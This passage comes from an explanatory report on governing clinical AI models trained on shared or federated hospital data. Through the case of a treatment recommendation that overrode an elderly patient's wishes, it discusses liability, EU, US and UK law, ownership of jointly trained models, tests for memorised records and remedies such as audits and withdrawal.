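| Steward (the network's coordinator) | Each hospital's influence, and what the format leaves out | The format and, with the partners, the aggregation rule |
| Access body | The purpose stated in the application | The conditions of approval |
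| Developer | Whether the advice changes when the patient's wishes do | The target, the training and the way the software displays a prediction |
| Hospital using the model | Whether intensive treatment rose after it installed the software | The settings, staff training and whether to use the model at all |
| Clinician | What this patient wanted, from her, her family or her GP's notes | Her treatment |

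The clinician had the best chance of preventing the harm to this patient, and a software suggestion does not excuse failing to ask the patient what she wanted. But no clinician could easily have seen the wider pattern. Suppose 1,000 such patients come to the hospital each year and 400 want comfort care. Doctors find this out in time for 360, and the other 40 get treatment they did not want. A doctor who treats 20 of the 1,000 would see fewer than one of these cases a year on average. The hospital could count all 40 if it recorded patients' wishes, and the developer could have found the tendency by testing the model before release.

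The large hospital bears less responsibility, since it supplied accurate records and did not choose how others would use them. The access body's share depends on whether it had the power to demand tests. The developer can blame the hospital's settings, the hospital can say that a regulator cleared the product, and the coordinator can show that it followed the partners' agreement. All three may be right, so a network needs to name one party to investigate the whole chain and require the others to give it their evidence.

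Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, argues that whoever is best able to control a risk should be responsible for it. It welcomed the National Commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink" for AI's mistakes. Medical Protection has an obvious interest in limiting doctors' liability, but the example supports its principle and also shows that different parties can control different parts of the same harm.

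### The law in December 2026

Under the GDPR, organisations that jointly decide why and how to use personal data are joint controllers. They must agree on who will carry out each duty and tell people the essence of that agreement. A person can exercise their data rights against any of the organisations. Hospitals that plan a federated model together will often be joint controllers, even though no records move between them. Peltonen and Chomutare regard joint control as a fragile compromise, because the GDPR was not written with distributed training in mind and countries interpret it differently.

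Joint control would do little for the woman in the example, because her family's complaint is about the advice rather than the use of her data. The GDPR also restricts decisions made entirely by software, but in this case a doctor made the final decision.

The EU AI Act deals more directly with how developers build a model. Developers of systems it classes as high-risk must use relevant and sufficiently representative training data, look for biases that could harm people, and document what they assume the data measure. A developer that predicted cost as a proxy for need would therefore have to record that assumption, and a regulator could question it.

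These duties do not apply yet. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It moved the start date to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency triage and public bodies' decisions about who qualifies for healthcare. The date is August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists medical devices in this later group, which will include most software that recommends treatment. Systems on the market by then will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly.

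A developer that follows the EU's official technical standards will be presumed to comply, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of those standards had appeared, on quality management. The Omnibus also extends the legal basis for some uses of personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This should make it easier to compare a model's accuracy between groups, but it gives no guidance on how to weigh survival against comfort.

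In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device and assesses whether it is safe and effective for its intended use. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Other American rules concern privacy and security. *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* (Bottomly, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Justice Department programme that restricts certain countries' access to bulk personal data, including genomes. If a federated model memorised genomes, someone could recover them from the model even though no records had left the hospitals.

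The UK also regulates medical software as a device, mainly for safety and performance. In 73% of the 761 responses to the National Commission's call for evidence, respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Respondents chose to take part, so this figure doesn't measure general opinion. The commission later recommended monitoring AI devices throughout their use and giving the public access to safety information, according to a summary by the Royal College of Radiologists (RCR).

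On October 6, the government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The existing rules still apply until ministers replace them. Medical Protection was disappointed that the commission made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law. The EU has already updated its product liability law with a directive that expressly includes software and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

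| Law | What it mainly protects | How far it reaches a model's priorities |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Privacy and control over personal data | Hardly at all |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Indirectly, through documented assumptions and human oversight |
| US and UK device rules | Safety and performance | Only if the priority makes the product unsafe or unfit for its stated use |
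| Law on consent to treatment | The patient's right to refuse | Not at all, but it protects the patient's own choice |

The strongest legal protection for the woman's wishes is therefore consent law, which is much older than AI. A patient who is able to decide can refuse treatment. In England, she can also refuse life-sustaining treatment in advance, but only in a signed and witnessed document, so a GP's note would not bind the hospital. But consent law protects patients one at a time and would not change the model's tendency.

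### Who owns a jointly trained model

Owning the records does not settle who owns the model. Copyright generally does not protect the facts in a medical record, and it is unclear whether it protects weights calculated by software. Trade secret law requires secrecy, which is hard to maintain when every site has a copy of the model. The sites have also all changed the same weights, so none of them can separate out and withdraw its own contribution.

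Peltonen and Chomutare ask who would hold the rights to a model trained on data from six institutions in five countries. They think current proposals either ignore the question or give simple answers that would not survive scrutiny by the offices that license universities' and hospitals' inventions.

The partners therefore have to settle ownership in a contract. Suppose the three hospitals own their model jointly and an insurer wants to license it. If every owner must approve, the small hospital can block the deal even though it supplied only 5% of the records. If any owner can license the model alone, the large hospital can go ahead over the others' objections. The coordinator could own it instead, which would give patients and buyers one organisation to deal with. The hospitals would then need written rights to use the model, see its test results and object to new uses.

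Whoever receives the licence fees should also have to monitor the model and fix problems. Otherwise, one party could collect the fees while another handles the complaints.

Boutros recommends a federation agreement that would define each institution's role. A patient would not be a party to the agreement, so she usually could not enforce it unless it gave her that right.

### Two American frameworks

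Bottomly and colleagues wrote their framework for US academic medical centres, drawing on the first year of NCI's federated network. Some of them work at NVIDIA, whose software they use as the main example. A committee first rates the data, which are high-risk if they include identifiable records or genomes. It then rates the model by its complexity and its effect on care. The two ratings determine what the governance committee reviews:

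| Data risk | Model risk | What the AI review covers |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Suitability, performance across sites, bias, memorisation, resistance to attack |
| High | Low | Memorisation, resistance to attack |
| Low | High | Suitability, performance across sites, bias, resistance to attack |
| Low | Low | A faster review |

Reviewers assess the planned model before training and repeat similar checks on the finished one. A separate security review vets the people with the most control over the network. These reviews do much to identify who is responsible for what, which Bottomly and colleagues say existing standards leave unclear between institutions.

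The list does not include value priorities. The nearest item is suitability, which covers ethical and social implications, so a committee could use it to ask whether the model respects patients' wishes. The ratings can also understate the risk of simple models that affect care. The cost algorithm that Obermeyer's team studied was simple, but it determined who got extra help. If a committee rated it low-risk because it was simple, the review would skip bias, the algorithm's main fault.

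Bottomly and colleagues suggest that, in a group of institutions, the site with the most mature AI governance could lead a central review. That would spare smaller hospitals work they lack the resources to do. But the leading site may also have built the model, in which case it would be judging its own choices.

Ryan, Leaphart and colleagues prepared the *Prototype Governance Framework for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets* (2026) for the US health department in July, but it is not official policy. It addresses an earlier stage and describes a public collection of de-identified patient records for training AI. The accompanying review, ASPE's *Governance Considerations for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets* (2026), draws on 34 sources.

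Patients would sit on the repository's governance committee alongside researchers and clinicians. Low-risk datasets would be open to everyone, while users of sensitive ones would sign an agreement limiting what they may use the data for and how long they may keep it. Institutions would keep full ownership of their data and explain how they obtained patients' consent. The repository would audit its governance at least once a year and publish the results.

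These are good rules for a dataset, but they mostly don't cover the trained model. A developer could delete the records on time and keep using a model trained on them. Ryan and colleagues do suggest listing prohibited uses, such as clinical decision-making without validation. A clause limiting any model trained on the data to the agreed purpose would close much of the gap.

### Whether a trained model may leave

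A developer who trains a model in a secure data environment may have to leave the model there. *Disclosure control of machine learning models*, a 2023 study, concluded that the existing rules for checking results were inadequate for trained models. Environments have since adopted very different policies.

Genomics England's *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models* allows researchers to train models inside the organisation's environment and take out suitable results, but not the models themselves. Genomics England will not approve a project that aims to export a model. UK LLC (2026), which holds linked data from long-running health studies, prohibits researchers from bringing AI models in or taking them out. Both organisations are reviewing their policies. HIC Services' *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* describes an established process for releasing models from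 the University of Dundee's environment.

medConfidential argues that researchers should take out knowledge instead of a large model that may contain patient data "in a way no one can check". They could test the model inside the environment and publish what they learn, such as which patients benefit from a drug. Its example is RECOVERY, the trial that showed that dexamethasone helped some COVID-19 patients. Doctors could read that finding, question it and act on it.

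RECOVERY is a limited example because it was a randomised trial, so it could show what the drug caused, whereas a model trained on past records mostly shows what tended to happen. A model that combines thousands of details to estimate one patient's risk also cannot be reduced to a sentence in a journal, so a hospital cannot use it on the next patient unless the model itself leaves the secure environment. DARE UK's *GRAIMATTER* describes a project that developed recommendations to help secure environments support AI training at scale.

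As a middle course, the steward could keep the model in a controlled system where hospitals submit a patient's details and receive a prediction. This would require a fast, reliable service that research environments were not built to provide, and attackers could still learn something from the predictions. But the steward would know who was using the model and could turn it off, which is nearly impossible once many hospitals have copies.

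### Tests for memorised records

A membership test checks whether someone could tell that a particular patient's record was in the training data. HIC Services' *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE* explains that most models give more confident answers about records they were trained on. Suppose a tester takes 500 training records and 500 new ones, and uses the model's confidence to guess which are which. Random guessing would get about 500 of the 1,000 right.

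The checkers need results for the most exposed patients as well as the average. A score of 520 out of 1,000 makes the leak look trivial, but the tester could have reached it by identifying 40 patients with rare diseases every time and guessing at random for the other 960.

Another test measures whether a model has memorised a specific detail. Bottomly and colleagues mention a measure for text models called exposure. Before training, the tester adds an invented secret to the data, such as a four-digit code for a fictional patient. After training, the tester ranks all 10,000 possible codes by the probability that the model gives them:

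exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the true code)

If the true code ranks first, exposure is 13.3, the highest possible score. If it ranks 5,000th, exposure is 1, about what chance would produce. A high score suggests that the model may also have memorised real details that appeared just as rarely.

Eastern England Secure Data Environment's *Eastern England SDE Researcher Model Disclosure Control SOP* (2026) turns such tests into a procedure. During development, researchers check for settings that make memorisation more likely, then simulate privacy attacks on the trained model. Staff use the results to decide whether to release the model, ask for changes or refuse release. The procedure weakens medConfidential's claim that nobody can check a model, but does not refute it, because a better attack might succeed where the simulated ones failed.

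Developers can reduce the risk with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much any one record can affect the model. The noise also makes the model less accurate, especially, in some cases, for small groups, whose patterns depend on few records. Encrypting the updates in a federated network hides them from the coordinator with little loss of accuracy, but does not stop the finished model from memorising records. In NVIDIA's tests, encryption made training take 20% longer and messages 15 times as large.

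The model that suggested ventilation for the 82-year-old woman could pass every one of these privacy tests.

### Remedies under each arrangement

Four measures could deal with such a model: an audit of its value priorities before release, ongoing conditions on its use, the power to withdraw it, and a way for patients to complain.

| Arrangement | Audit before release | Continuing conditions | Withdrawal | Patients' complaints |
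|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data trust | The trustee can demand one in the licence | The trustee must enforce them loyally | Only if the licence provides for it | Beneficiaries can sue the trustee |
| Data cooperative | Members can vote to require one | Strong if the cooperative hosts the model | Strong if it hosts the model | Members can use their votes, others cannot |
| Access body | It can make release depend on one | It can write them into the permit | Weak after the developer downloads the model | In Europe, people will be able to complain to the body |
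| Federated network | Partners can require one, and each site can run its own | They depend on the partners' agreement | Each site can stop using its own copy | Usually through the patient's own hospital |

An audit could use dilemmas like those in VALUEPRISM, or test directly whether a model responds to what patients want. For example, the auditor could write 200 cases in which both intensive treatment and comfort care are defensible, and give the model two versions of each. The patient wants every possible treatment in one version and comfort care in the other. If doctors change their recommendation between versions in 170 cases and the model does so in 30, the model clearly gives too little weight to patients' wishes, even if nobody knows exactly how many recommendations should change.

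Access bodies, and any trustees who control scarce data, are best placed to insist on an audit. A federated network can add local tests, which matter because patients and treatment options differ between hospitals. Whoever sets the pass mark is making a value judgement, so they should publish the mark and their reasons for it.

Someone has to check that the conditions on use are met. The hospital could be required to report each year how often doctors accepted the model's suggestions and how often the treatment matched the patient's recorded wishes. The National Commission has proposed more regular performance reports for AI devices, according to HTN. Those reports would miss the 40 unwanted treatments in the example unless they covered patients' wishes as well as accuracy.

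Withdrawal is easiest when one organisation hosts the model, as READ-COOP does, because it can remove the model for every user at once. A federated network has to persuade each hospital to delete its copy, unless their agreement requires it. Regulators can also act against unsafe medical devices, but they may not count a tendency to recommend one defensible treatment over another as unsafe.

Removing a model can also harm the patients it was helping. In this case, the hospitals could turn off the treatment suggestion and keep the risk prediction while the developer worked on the problem. The agreement should specify who can order the suggestion turned off in an emergency and who can restore it.

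A complaints procedure works only if patients or their families know that a model was involved. The hospital must tell them and keep a record of the model's version, its output and the doctor's decision. In *Our response to the National Commission recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England, calls for easy routes to raise concerns. It also stresses that no organisation can manage AI's risks alone.

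Hospitals should pass complaints on to the network. If one in 20 of the 40 affected families complained, the hospital would receive two complaints a year and might treat them as unrelated. Ten similar hospitals would receive 20 between them. A network that collected these complaints could notice the pattern, order a new audit and tell the families what it had changed.
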